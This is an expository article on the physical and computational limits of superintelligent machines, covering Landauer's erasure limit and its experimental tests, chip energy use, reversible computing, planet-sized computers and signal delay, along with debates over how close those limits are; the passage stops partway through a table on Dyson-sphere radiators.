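# Physical and computational limits on superintelligent machines

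## What a physical limit on a thinking machine means

Every computer is a physical object, so the laws of physics limit what it can do. A given amount of matter in a given volume can store only so much information, a given amount of energy can drive only so many steps per second, and a machine that erases information gives off heat. Since the 1960s, physicists and computer scientists have calculated these limits, and writers on artificial intelligence have used them to ask how far a machine could surpass the human mind. The machines they consider range from better chips to planet-sized computers and black holes.

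### Basic terms

A bit is the information needed to settle one choice between two equally likely alternatives, such as the result of a coin toss. Ten bits settle a choice among 1,024 alternatives, and n bits settle a choice among 2^n. The entropy of a litre of air is the number of bits needed to specify its exact microscopic state, including where each molecule is, when only large-scale facts such as its temperature and pressure are known. If W microscopic states fit those facts and all are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ W bits. (Physics textbooks write it as k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so one bit equals k ln 2.) A memory stores data by being in one distinguishable state rather than another, so the largest entropy a lump of matter can have is also the largest number of bits it can store.

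A logical operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as flipping a bit depending on the value of another bit. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, a two-state quantum system whose state is a weighted combination of 0 and 1. A full description of n qubits takes 2^n weights, but measuring them yields only n bits.

In 1936 Alan Turing described a minimal model of computation, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each symbol and each internal state, the rules fix what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Nobody has found a step-by-step method of calculation that such a machine cannot carry out, given enough time and tape. The Church–Turing thesis generalizes this observation. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) states it as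 the claim that a person with unlimited resources can compute a function on the natural numbers if and only if some Turing machine can.

There are problems that no Turing machine can solve, and the halting problem is the standard example. Solving it would require a single checker, a program that takes any program together with any input and always reports correctly whether that program would eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to write a program D, which takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the checker reports "stops", D loops forever; if it reports "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker reports, so the checker is wrong about D, and no such checker can exist. The argument doesn't depend on speed, so faster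 hardware doesn't help. Many individual programs are still easy to settle, since the proof rules out only a method that works for all of them. A device that had such a method would be performing hypercomputation, which means computing something that no Turing machine can compute, however long it runs.

### Ceilings, designs and mechanisms

Writing about ultimate computers often fails to distinguish between a ceiling, a design that reaches the ceiling, and a mechanism that gets useful work out of the design. For heat engines, the ceiling is the largest fraction of heat that any engine running between a given hot source and cold sink can turn into work. Sadi Carnot, who found this limit in 1824, also described a design that reaches it exactly, an idealised cycle. But the cycle reaches the limit only by running infinitely slowly, so it delivers no power. Pulling a train takes a working mechanism,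 with valves, a boiler and a driver, and the efficiency limit doesn't explain how to build one.

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a computer of a given radius and energy can hold, and the Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a quantum system of a given energy can move from one distinguishable state to another. A black hole would reach the storage limit, but that doesn't explain how anyone would load a program into it or read the answer out. A high physical limit is therefore not enough to show that a future machine will be powerful. It is also a mistake to conclude from the failure of one design that the limit is lower for the others.

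### Superintelligence and its forms

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field that matters. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the three forms he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that together they far outperform any one of them, and does best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans do intellectual work that other animals cannot.

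A speed superintelligence's only advantage is that it thinks faster, so a cap on operations per second limits it directly. The speed of light also limits it, because a mind spread over a large machine has to wait for signals to cross it. For a collective superintelligence, total memory and energy limit how many members it can have, and the time and energy needed to communicate limit how much each member gains from the others.

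Physical limits are harder to apply to quality. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) adapts a remark by the novelist Vernor Vinge to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has run the experiment on an accurately simulated dog, and that a 1980s processor too slow for live speech recognition could do it if someone sped it up. The processor is a fair example, but someone has to write the speech-recognition program first, and the dog has no such program for chess. In one sense, quality does reduce to speed, because a person with pencil and paper could execute any program by hand, even that of a far better mind, but would die long before reaching an interesting result. Limits on speed and memory therefore affect quality only because a better method needs time and memory to run, and they cannot be used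 to predict whether anyone will find that method. The halting problem constrains all three forms alike.

### The dispute over how close the limits are

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think the physical limits on machine intelligence are very high. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, argues that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, if not millions or billions. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while the fastest neurons, by their figures, fire about a hundred times per second, a ratio of at least ten million. They calculate that even if a machine needed a thousand sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, it would still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

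They specify that the thousand steps cover passing a spike along, but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They report no scientific consensus on how many steps that computation takes, though they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand more in series. Some neurons fire several times faster than a hundred times per second, which lowers the ratio without changing the argument. The larger gap is that the calculation covers only the number of steps in series. A brain has tens of billions of neurons working in parallel, and a machine needs hardware, memory and power for all of them at once. The estimate is a reasonable lower bound on the serial speed that physics allows, but it does not establish their further claim that machines could get near the physical limits on every count where brains fall short.

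Walsh predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass people in 30 or 40 years, though he is often read as denying that they will. He doubts that a machine will redesign itself, get better at redesigning itself, and so grow in intelligence exponentially. Two of his six arguments concern limits. One begins with physical limits, such as the speed of light and quantum uncertainty, and moves on to regularities that emerge in complex systems, such as Dunbar's number, a ceiling of 100 to 250 stable relationships in human social groups. Intelligence may have similar ceilings, and Walsh sees little reason to assume that they lie far above the human level. He grants that the physical limits on an electronic or quantum machine are probably much higher than the biological limits on a brain.

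His other argument is about computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a machine a million times faster can increase n by only about 20 in the same time. Walsh concedes that this applies to worst cases, and that AI mostly relies on rules of thumb that do well in practice. But he adds that those rules also have limits, and that some problems will be hard to solve even approximately.

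Yampolskiy had made much the same case a year earlier in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). He cites work on ultimate limits by Bremermann, Bekenstein, Lloyd and others, and calls the existence of such limits indisputable. He suspects that software may be the bigger obstacle. Checkers is a solved game, so more intelligence cannot improve on perfect play, and some other problems are unsolvable at any level of intelligence.

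In his 2017 assessment of Walsh's arguments, Yampolskiy accepted that the limits exist but questioned whether they matter, because they may be too far off for any machine to reach in practice. He also pointed out that a machine does not need to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent. Both points are sound. His suggestion that the physical constants might change faster than machines improve is weaker, because it depends on variations that physicists have not confirmed.

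Walsh and Yampolskiy also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh notes that if each round of self-improvement adds half as much as the one before, the total never passes double the starting point. Yampolskiy replies with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms shrink while the sum grows without bound. But the first million terms of that series add up to only about 14.4, so a quantity with no upper limit can still grow too slowly to matter much in practice. Neither author has measurements to show which series self-improving software would follow. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) judges Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive", in part because of Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a human.

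So the disagreement is about how far away the limits are, and neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy calculates this for the physical ones. It can be calculated for storage, speed and heat, but nobody has a formula for the emergent kind of limit that Walsh has in mind.

Some limits come from outside the machine. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point to chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, do worse than historical averages after about ten days. Because the error multiplies at a steady rate, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only a fixed amount, and quantum uncertainty limits how precise those measurements can be. Readers of the essay objected that a machine can fall well short of omniscience and still far surpass humans, and that people already cope with bad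 weather by building roofs. Both objections are fair, but a bigger computer still does not supply information its owner could never measure.

### Yardsticks

Numbers like 10^30 operations per second are easier to interpret when compared with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The brain's computing power is far less certain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating it. One method uses the brain's energy budget and the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release. His unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers written in scientific notation. A chip performs many logical operations to complete one FLOP.

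In a 2020 estimate, the philosopher Carlsmith finds it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second is enough to match what the brain does. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. The estimate also assumes the right software and enough memory, which is a large assumption. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose author lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connection strengths, and so had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

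The most useful figures for current machines come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI. In September 2026 it listed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A machine working at 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 16,000 years to do that much computing. Epoch's figure is probably out of date, because Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, developers seldom publish such numbers, and Epoch estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

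Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest data centre by power, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware in November 2026. Colossus 2 is second, with about 946 megawatts. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the two could be wrong. A November report listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. The record for power has been doubling every ten months.

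The electricity New Carlisle uses could power about 50 million brains. Epoch AI estimated in September that it had the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 low-precision operations per second at its peak. By Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power, that equals 700,000 brains, so the brain would do around 80 times as much computing per watt. At the bottom of his range, the two would be about equally efficient, and at the top, the brain would be several thousand times more efficient.

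### Questions for every proposal

The bounds of physics give numbers for storage and speed. A working machine needs a good deal more, and most of the proposals in the following sections leave the rest unspecified. The same questions go to each of them:

- How much does it store, and in which physical states do the bits sit?
- How fast does it run, and does the figure describe one chain of steps or a total over many parts working side by side?
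- How do data get in and out, and how long does that take compared with the computation itself?
- How does it get rid of errors? Heat and stray disturbances corrupt every physical memory, and the record of each corrected error has to go somewhere.
- How does it learn? Something has to change its internal state for the better, using data from somewhere.
- How does it act on its surroundings, and how soon does it find out what its actions did?

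## Silicon chips and the heat cost of erasing a bit

AI today runs on silicon chips, and improving them is the most conventional way to build a faster machine. How much faster they can get depends largely on heat. A chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, so the energy it uses per step determines how many steps per second a given power supply and cooling system can support. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that one kind of step, erasing a bit, must release a minimum amount of heat, whatever the chip's design.

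### Resetting one bit to zero

Picture a memory that stores one bit as the position of a small particle. Two wells lie side by side with a barrier between them. A particle in the left well means 0, and a particle in the right well means 1. Resetting the memory to zero means ending with the particle on the left, whichever side it started on. Landauer's minimum follows in four steps:

1. Before the reset, the particle is equally likely to be in either well. The memory has two possible states, so its entropy is one bit, or k ln 2 in textbook units.
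2. After the reset there is only one possible state, and the entropy is zero. The memory has lost k ln 2.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall on average. The surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q is at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

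Resetting a bit releases heat because the same procedure has to work whether the bit is 0 or 1. If the memory is known to hold a 1, a reversible procedure can move the particle to the left, in principle without releasing any heat. A reset that works for either value has to bring two different starting states to the same end state. The laws of motion never merge two microscopic states into one, so the difference between them passes into the random motion of nearby molecules. Logic gates erase information in the same way whenever several inputs lead to the same output. An AND gate, for example, gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs.

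The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a machine at 3 kelvin could erase a bit with a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature. Unless its surroundings were just as cold, however, the machine would need a refrigerator, which would use up the energy saved.

### The experimental test

For half a century nobody could measure so little heat, and some philosophers of physics argued that the derivations were circular. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) reported the first direct test in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, using a memory much like the one above. They switched a laser beam between two points in water 10,000 times a second, creating two wells 0.9 micrometres apart that could hold a silica bead two micrometres wide. At full laser power, the barrier between the wells was more than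 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance.

To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT over one second. They then moved the water cell so that the flow pushed the bead towards the chosen well with steadily increasing force, and raised the barrier again. A camera tracked the bead 502 times a second, and they calculated the heat from the force and the bead's movement, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles. As the cycles got longer, the mean heat levelled off at the Landauer limit. The limit applies only to the average. Some individual runs gave off less heat, and in a few the bead took up heat from the water, because a random kick carried it the right way.

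*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015), a longer account of the experiment, fits the data and puts the heat of an infinitely slow erasure at 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.693 kT, with an error of about 0.15 kT on each point. The agreement is good, but it depends on two approximations. First, the team did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, and relied on simulations that put this heat at about 10% of the limit. (The paper prints this as 0.7 kT, presumably a slip for 0.07.) Second, the reset failed in some runs, and the team averaged only over those that ended in the right well. A reset that succeeds with probability p has a lower minimum heat, kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which is only 0.49 kT at 95% success. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), which reports a later test with a different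 kind of trap, describes the 2012 result as a test under partial erasure.

The experiment confirms the limit, but the apparatus would be impractical as a computer. Over one cycle, the laser beam carried roughly 10^20 times as much energy as the heat being studied.

### Why erasing quickly costs more

The bead gives off extra heat because of friction. The force needed to push it through water is proportional to its speed, and crossing a distance d in time τ requires a speed of d/τ. The work against friction is therefore proportional to d²/τ, so halving the time doubles the extra heat. In the bead experiment, the extra heat was about 8 kT divided by the duration in seconds, so a five-second push released 1.6 kT on top of the minimum of 0.69 kT.

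Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated how small the excess can get if the experimenter has full control over the shape of the wells. The least work W satisfies

ln 2 + V/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2V/(Dτ),

where V is the variance of the particle's starting position and D is its diffusion coefficient. V/D is roughly the time the particle takes to wander from one well to the other. The two bounds differ by a factor of four because a very fast erasure only has to push the particle just past the midpoint, half the usual distance, and can let it settle afterwards. Bérut's hand-tuned procedure had between five and six times the smallest possible excess.

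Bringing the wells closer together greatly reduces the excess, which grows with the square of the distance between them. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) stored a bit in the position of a tiny cantilever that vibrates in air about 1,100 times a second, with wells about 10 nanometres apart. By their figures, the excess for a given duration is about 2,000 times smaller than for the bead. They found that for erasures shorter than about two vibrations, the work required grows more slowly as erasure gets faster than the slow-erasure formula predicts, provided a well-chosen procedure steers the cantilever. They found such procedures by training a neural network with an evolutionary algorithm.

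Friction of this kind explains little of the heat from a chip. An electron diffuses across ten nanometres of silicon in well under a picosecond, so by the same formula a nanosecond erasure would release hardly more heat than the minimum. Reliability matters more, because a barrier of height E fails with a probability of roughly e^(-E/kT) at each opportunity. If a chip has 80 billion transistors and a tenth of them switch on each of 1.8 billion clock ticks per second, it performs about 5 × 10^26 switches a year. To expect fewer than one accidental flip a year, its designers need barriers of about 61 kT, nearly 90 times the Landauer limit, and an ordinary circuit dissipates that energy as heat at every switch.

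### What chips use now

In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimate that a transistor in a 5-nanometre process dissipates about 10^-16 joules per logical operation. That is about 35,000 times the Landauer limit.

Reilly and Lloyd's figure is right to within a factor of about two for Nvidia's H100 chip. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists the H100 as having 80 billion transistors, running at 1.83 billion clock ticks per second and drawing 700 watts. If a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, as is typical, each switch uses about 5 × 10^-17 joules, including its share of the energy used in the wiring. The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips are more efficient.

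At the H100's peak speed, each arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules, or 240 million times the Landauer limit. The ratio is much larger than for a single transistor switch because each operation takes about 15,000 switches on this chip.

Even a minimal multiplier erases many bits. Ho and colleagues describe a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers using 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add three bits) and 4 half adders (which add two). Each AND gate outputs one bit and each adder outputs two, for a total of 40 bits, of which 8 are the answer. The next multiplication overwrites all 40. The circuit's size grows roughly as the square of the length of the numbers, so an 8-bit multiplier overwrites about 160 bits and a 16-bit one about 640.

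Moving data often takes more energy than the arithmetic. In Ho and colleagues' table of typical energy use, one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules in the arithmetic circuit itself, while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about as much energy as 500 operations on it. Most of the energy goes into charging wires, whose capacitance per centimetre has barely changed in 15 years.

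### How much room is left

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how far AI could improve before it reaches physical limits. Their paper, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They measure progress in effective compute, which treats halving the computing a program needs for the same result as equivalent to doubling the hardware. They estimate gains of about 2 orders of magnitude from current kinds of chips, about 6 in total from chips near the Landauer limit, and about 13 from software. They call the work a rough research note.

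The 2 comes from Ho and colleagues, who add up the energy for switching transistors and charging wires, using a range for each quantity. Their optimal chip switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors per 4-bit operation, at 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules each, and runs at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Random draws from these ranges give a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, or 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations, about 200 times what the H100 achieves. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The low end of their range for wire length mainly reflects wires inside the arithmetic unit. Because moving data to and from memory takes so much energy, real chips may not reach the ceiling.

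The estimate of 6 orders of magnitude starts from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and about 10 erasures per operation. Eight of these occur because two 8-bit numbers go in and only one comes out, and the other two or so come from intermediate steps. This gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. But 10 erasures is far too few for an ordinary circuit, since the 8-bit multiplier above overwrites about 160 bits. Reliable switches also need 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. With both corrections, the possible improvement falls to between 2,000-fold and 20,000-fold, or 3 to 4 orders of magnitude. Reaching 6 would require circuits that clear most of their intermediate results without erasing them.

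The estimate of 13 orders of magnitude has the least support. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They extrapolate that GPT-6, which did not exist when Forethought published the note, would take 10^29 operations to train, and infer that software could become at least 5 orders of magnitude more efficient. They add another 4 to 12 for better data and better algorithms than the brain's, citing a forthcoming estimate by Davidson, and take the midpoint of the resulting range, 9 to 17.

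Each part of that sum is doubtful. The lifetime figure matches Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 operations per second, sustained for about 30 years. His plausible range spans 4 orders of magnitude. Grok 4, the largest known training run, used 200 times less computing than Forethought assumed for GPT-6. The biggest contribution, the extra 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, does not come from physics. A gain of 13 orders of magnitude would let a single H100 complete the assumed GPT-6 training run in about ten seconds. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but the estimate gives little reason to expect it.

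### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that erase information. Reversible computation avoids such steps, and its standard building block is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and returns three. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, so it erases no information. The third bit ends as the AND of the first two if it starts as 0, and as their NAND (the opposite of AND) if it starts as 1. NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

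Every gate leaves its inputs behind, so a long calculation fills the memory with scratch work. Erasing this scratch work would release the heat that the gates had avoided. Bennett (1973) showed how to avoid this in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*. The machine runs the calculation forwards, recording every step, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the scratch memory to its blank state and leaves only the input and the answer. This roughly doubles the running time, but the record needs memory for every step.

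In 1989 Bennett found a way to use much less memory. Suppose an ordinary machine needs T steps and S units of memory. For any ε greater than zero, a reversible machine that keeps its input can do the same computation in either of two ways:

- in time O(T^(1+ε)) with memory O(S log T), or
- in time O(T) with memory O(S·T^ε).

Here O(...) means "at most a constant times", and in both cases the constant grows quickly as ε shrinks.

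The method saves the state of the machine at intervals. To clear a saved state, the machine has to recompute it from an earlier one. It can advance two stretches by running the first, running the second and then running the first backwards, which takes three runs and leaves nothing in between. Applying the same trick to blocks of stretches, and to blocks of those blocks, gives the last row of this table for a calculation divided into 1,024 stretches:

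| Schedule | Runs of a stretch | Most saved states at once |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every state until the end | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| Blocks of 32 | 3,969 | 63 |
| Blocks of 2 | 59,049 | 11 |

Reilly and Lloyd write that reversibility increases the memory needed by only a constant factor. That is too optimistic if time also matters, because the methods that need almost no extra memory can take exponentially longer. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* covers the tradeoffs between these methods and faster ones that need more memory. Even a reversible machine has to erase the records of the errors it corrects.

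In hardware, reversible logic usually means adiabatic circuits, which raise and lower their voltages gradually and return the charge to the power supply. Taking ten times as long over each step cuts the heat to about a tenth. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for such circuits, the charge has no path back unless the circuit first undoes the computation that put it there. Erasing a bit in a real circuit therefore wastes the full switching energy, which is thousands of times the Landauer limit, so reversible logic could save energy long before chips get near that limit.

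Published work on reversible and thermodynamic hardware is still far from producing a working AI chip. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews an experiment in which researchers moved charge across a resistor without erasing known information, and dissipated much less than kT ln 2. RENESIS turns an ordinary circuit design into a reversible one and compares the energy recovered with the energy used by the extra wires and backward steps, but it calculates both with an energy model, and someone still has to build the circuits and measure them. Thermodynamic hardware uses thermal noise instead of suppressing it. The cantilever of Barros and colleagues is a useful measured example, but it stores one bit, and the reported work excludes the energy used by its control electronics.

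Cost is another obstacle. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an H100 cost about $30,000 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Running adiabatic chips at a tenth of the speed would save most of the $3,000, but would take ten times as many chips to do the same work. Few buyers would accept that unless chips became much cheaper relative to electricity.

### The claimed gap between AI and the brain

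Reilly and Lloyd argue that current AI is about 10^5 times less efficient than the brain, because training a large language model takes megawatts of power while a brain with comparable performance runs on about 20 watts. They conclude that digital designs are fundamentally limited.

The comparison is between the power used in training and the power a brain runs on. But training lasts for months and its result can run as many copies, while a brain takes decades to learn and learns for only one person. Comparing total energy is fairer. A 2-megawatt training run draws 100,000 times the power of a 20-watt brain. Over 100 days, it uses about 1.7 × 10^13 joules, roughly 900 times the 2 × 10^10 or so joules that the brain uses in its first 30 years.

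Larger training runs widen the energy gap further. At the H100's peak efficiency, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 training operations would take about 3.6 × 10^14 joules, or 18,000 times what the brain uses in 30 years, and real runs are less efficient than that. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, it does about 36 times as many per joule as the H100, and Grok 4's training took 500 times as many operations as the brain does in 30 years. Multiplied together, these two factors give the 18,000-fold gap. The larger factor comes from how AI systems learn and how much they are trained on, so better chips would not remove it. This split is as uncertain as Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power.

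Reilly and Lloyd also describe biological systems as operating close to thermodynamic limits. That description fits chemistry better than thought. Breaking a covalent bond takes about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, some 55 times the Landauer limit. But at body temperature, 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, so a 20-watt brain that performs 10^15 operations per second uses about seven million times the Landauer minimum on each.

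## Computers the size of planets and solar systems

A machine can be made more powerful with better chips, which get more computing out of each joule, or by making it bigger, which gives it more matter to hold bits and more energy to run on. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the computational neuroscientist Sandberg (1999) worked out how far known physics would let the second approach go, using the "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet or larger. Anyone designing one has to balance the constraints of gravity, heat removal, bandwidth and signal delay.

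### A planet-sized design

Sandberg's first design, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like carbon 9,000 kilometres in radius, with about 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processors are about 0.3 millimetres across and switch once per picosecond (10^-12 seconds), the time light takes to cross one. They form a layer 1,350 metres deep at the surface, where they are easiest to cool, and the optical links between processors fill the interior. Fusion reactors outside the ball supply the power.

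Some of the figures Sandberg gives don't follow from these dimensions. He lists 5 × 10^37 processors, but only about 5 × 10^28 of that size fit in the layer. If each does one operation at a time, the total is about 5 × 10^40 operations per second, not the 10^49 he states. Each processor could, however, contain many smaller ones working in parallel. He puts the memory at up to 10^47 bits, but at the density he quotes for molecular storage, about ten atoms per bit, the layer would hold about 7 × 10^45 bits.

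Gravity limits the size of a solid, ball-shaped computer. The weight of the outer layers squeezes the centre, where the pressure is 2πGρ²R²/3 for a ball of density ρ and radius R. Sandberg roughly estimates that carbon bonds break at 1.6 × 10^11 pascals, which limits a solid diamond ball to a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. Halving the density would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross. He also considers supporting larger structures with rotation, electric charge or streams of magnetic pellets, and finds no physical limit on the size of a well-balanced one. However, the pellets would lose energy as radiation whenever they changed direction.

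Heat is a bigger problem for large machines than for small ones, because volume grows faster than surface area. If the machinery can withstand 1,000 K and gives off P watts per cubic metre, a sphere of it can have a radius of at most 170/P kilometres. A human brain gives off roughly 16,000 watts per cubic metre, so a sphere producing heat at that rate could have a radius of at most about 10 metres.

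Zeus can be so large only because it gives off very little heat. It runs at 4 K, about a degree warmer than the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space. At that temperature it can radiate only 10^10 watts, about ten times the power of the New Carlisle data centre. At the Landauer limit, that much power can erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second. No more than one operation in 200 million can therefore erase a bit, and the rest have to be reversible. If every operation erased a bit, the surface would have to be at about 2,000 K to radiate the heat.

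A colder machine also erases memory more slowly. Clearing the whole memory once would take about 850,000 years at 4 K, but only about 16 months at 300 K. For a radiator of fixed size, the number of bits a machine can erase per second grows with the cube of its temperature, because the heat it radiates grows with the fourth power of temperature while the energy needed to erase each bit grows in direct proportion to temperature. Cooling a machine therefore lets it erase more bits per joule but fewer per second.

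Bandwidth requires both space and energy. Each processor in Zeus has 100 links, and on average only one of them reaches a distant part of the ball. Even so, the links take up about 2,200 times as much room as the processors. The problem gets worse as the ball's radius R increases, because at a fixed density of processors, the number of processors grows as R³ and the volume of the links as R⁴.

Sending a bit through a link with noise temperature T takes at least about kT of energy. If Zeus lost all of that energy as heat, its 10^10 watts would allow each link about 70 bits per second, while the processor at either end performed 10^12 operations per second. Sandberg expects the actual loss to be a few orders of magnitude smaller, which would raise the rate to perhaps 70,000 bits per second. That is still very little for processors this fast, so Zeus would suit work that needs a lot of local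 computing and very little communication.

Sandberg leaves software out of his calculations. He warns that the limits on learning, algorithms and reliable programming might be harder to overcome than the physical ones.

### Signal delay

Sandberg's second design, Uranos, is a Dyson sphere. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. Uranos is a swarm of separate collectors and computers orbiting a Sun-like star at one astronomical unit (the distance from the Earth to the Sun). It uses the roughly 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of material in the solar system outside the Sun, not counting hydrogen and helium. If it turns 30% of the star's light into usable power, it has about 1.2 × 10^26 watts (Sandberg gives 3 × 10^25). At its working temperature of 395 K, it could use that power to erase about 3 × 10^46 bits per second,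 roughly 10^14 times as many as Zeus.

But Uranos is enormous, and no signal can cross it faster than light. The delays are easy to calculate:

- The Earth is about 12,750 kilometres across. At 300,000 kilometres per second, light crosses it in about 43 milliseconds. A part that takes one step per nanosecond takes 43 million steps in that time.
- A shell with a radius of one astronomical unit is about 300 million kilometres across. Light takes about 1,000 seconds to cross it, and the same part takes 10^12 steps.

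Sandberg compares machines by a ratio S, the time a signal takes to cross the system divided by the time for one step. S is about 1 for the human brain and less than 0.01 for a 1999 microprocessor. With picosecond steps, S is about 4 × 10^10 for Zeus and 7 × 10^14 for Uranos.

A delay this long severely slows a single train of thought. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, and the data for successive steps lie on opposite sides of the shell, the calculation completes about 86 steps a day. An ordinary chip that held all the data would run it a trillion times faster. A calculation can keep up one step per nanosecond only if everything each step depends on is within 30 centimetres.

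A human mind takes hundreds of milliseconds to act as a whole, so by Sandberg's estimate a humanlike mind running at normal speed could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. A mind running a million times faster, as Bostrom suggested a machine might, would have to fit within about 30 metres. A speed superintelligence would therefore gain little from being the size of a planet. It could use the extra matter to store information, but fetching anything from the far side of the Earth would take 43 milliseconds, which the mind would experience as about 12 hours.

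Communication delays slow loosely linked work much less. If a billion computers each work on their own part of a problem for a day and then spend 1,000 seconds exchanging results, they lose about 1% of their time. A collective superintelligence could therefore search through separate possibilities or run many independent simulations on a very large scale. Its members would still be isolated from one another, because if they thought a million times faster than people, a message across the shell would seem to them to take 32 years.

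Sandberg suggests that a large mind could stay unified if fast local parts did most of the processing and slower, higher levels only adjusted them. He points out that people often react before they are aware of what they are reacting to. The comparison applies to tasks that the local parts can finish by themselves, but not to a long proof in which every step depends on a result from another part of the mind.

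### How large the radiator must be

A Dyson sphere can't store the energy it collects for long, so in a steady state it has to radiate as much as it absorbs. That ties its temperature to its size. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 K, that is 459 watts per square metre. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so a sphere at this temperature needs an area of 8.3 × 10^23 square metres, or a radius of about 1.7 astronomical units.

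Erasing a bit at 300 K takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so the Sun's output is enough for at most about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second. At 10 K the minimum energy is a thirtieth as much, so the same output is enough for 30 times as many erasures. But each square metre of the sphere's surface then radiates 30⁴, or 810,000, times less heat, so the sphere has to be 900 times wider to radiate the same total.

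| Temperature of the sphere | Radius (astronomical units) | Erasures per second | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 4 × 10^46 | 2.6 minutes |
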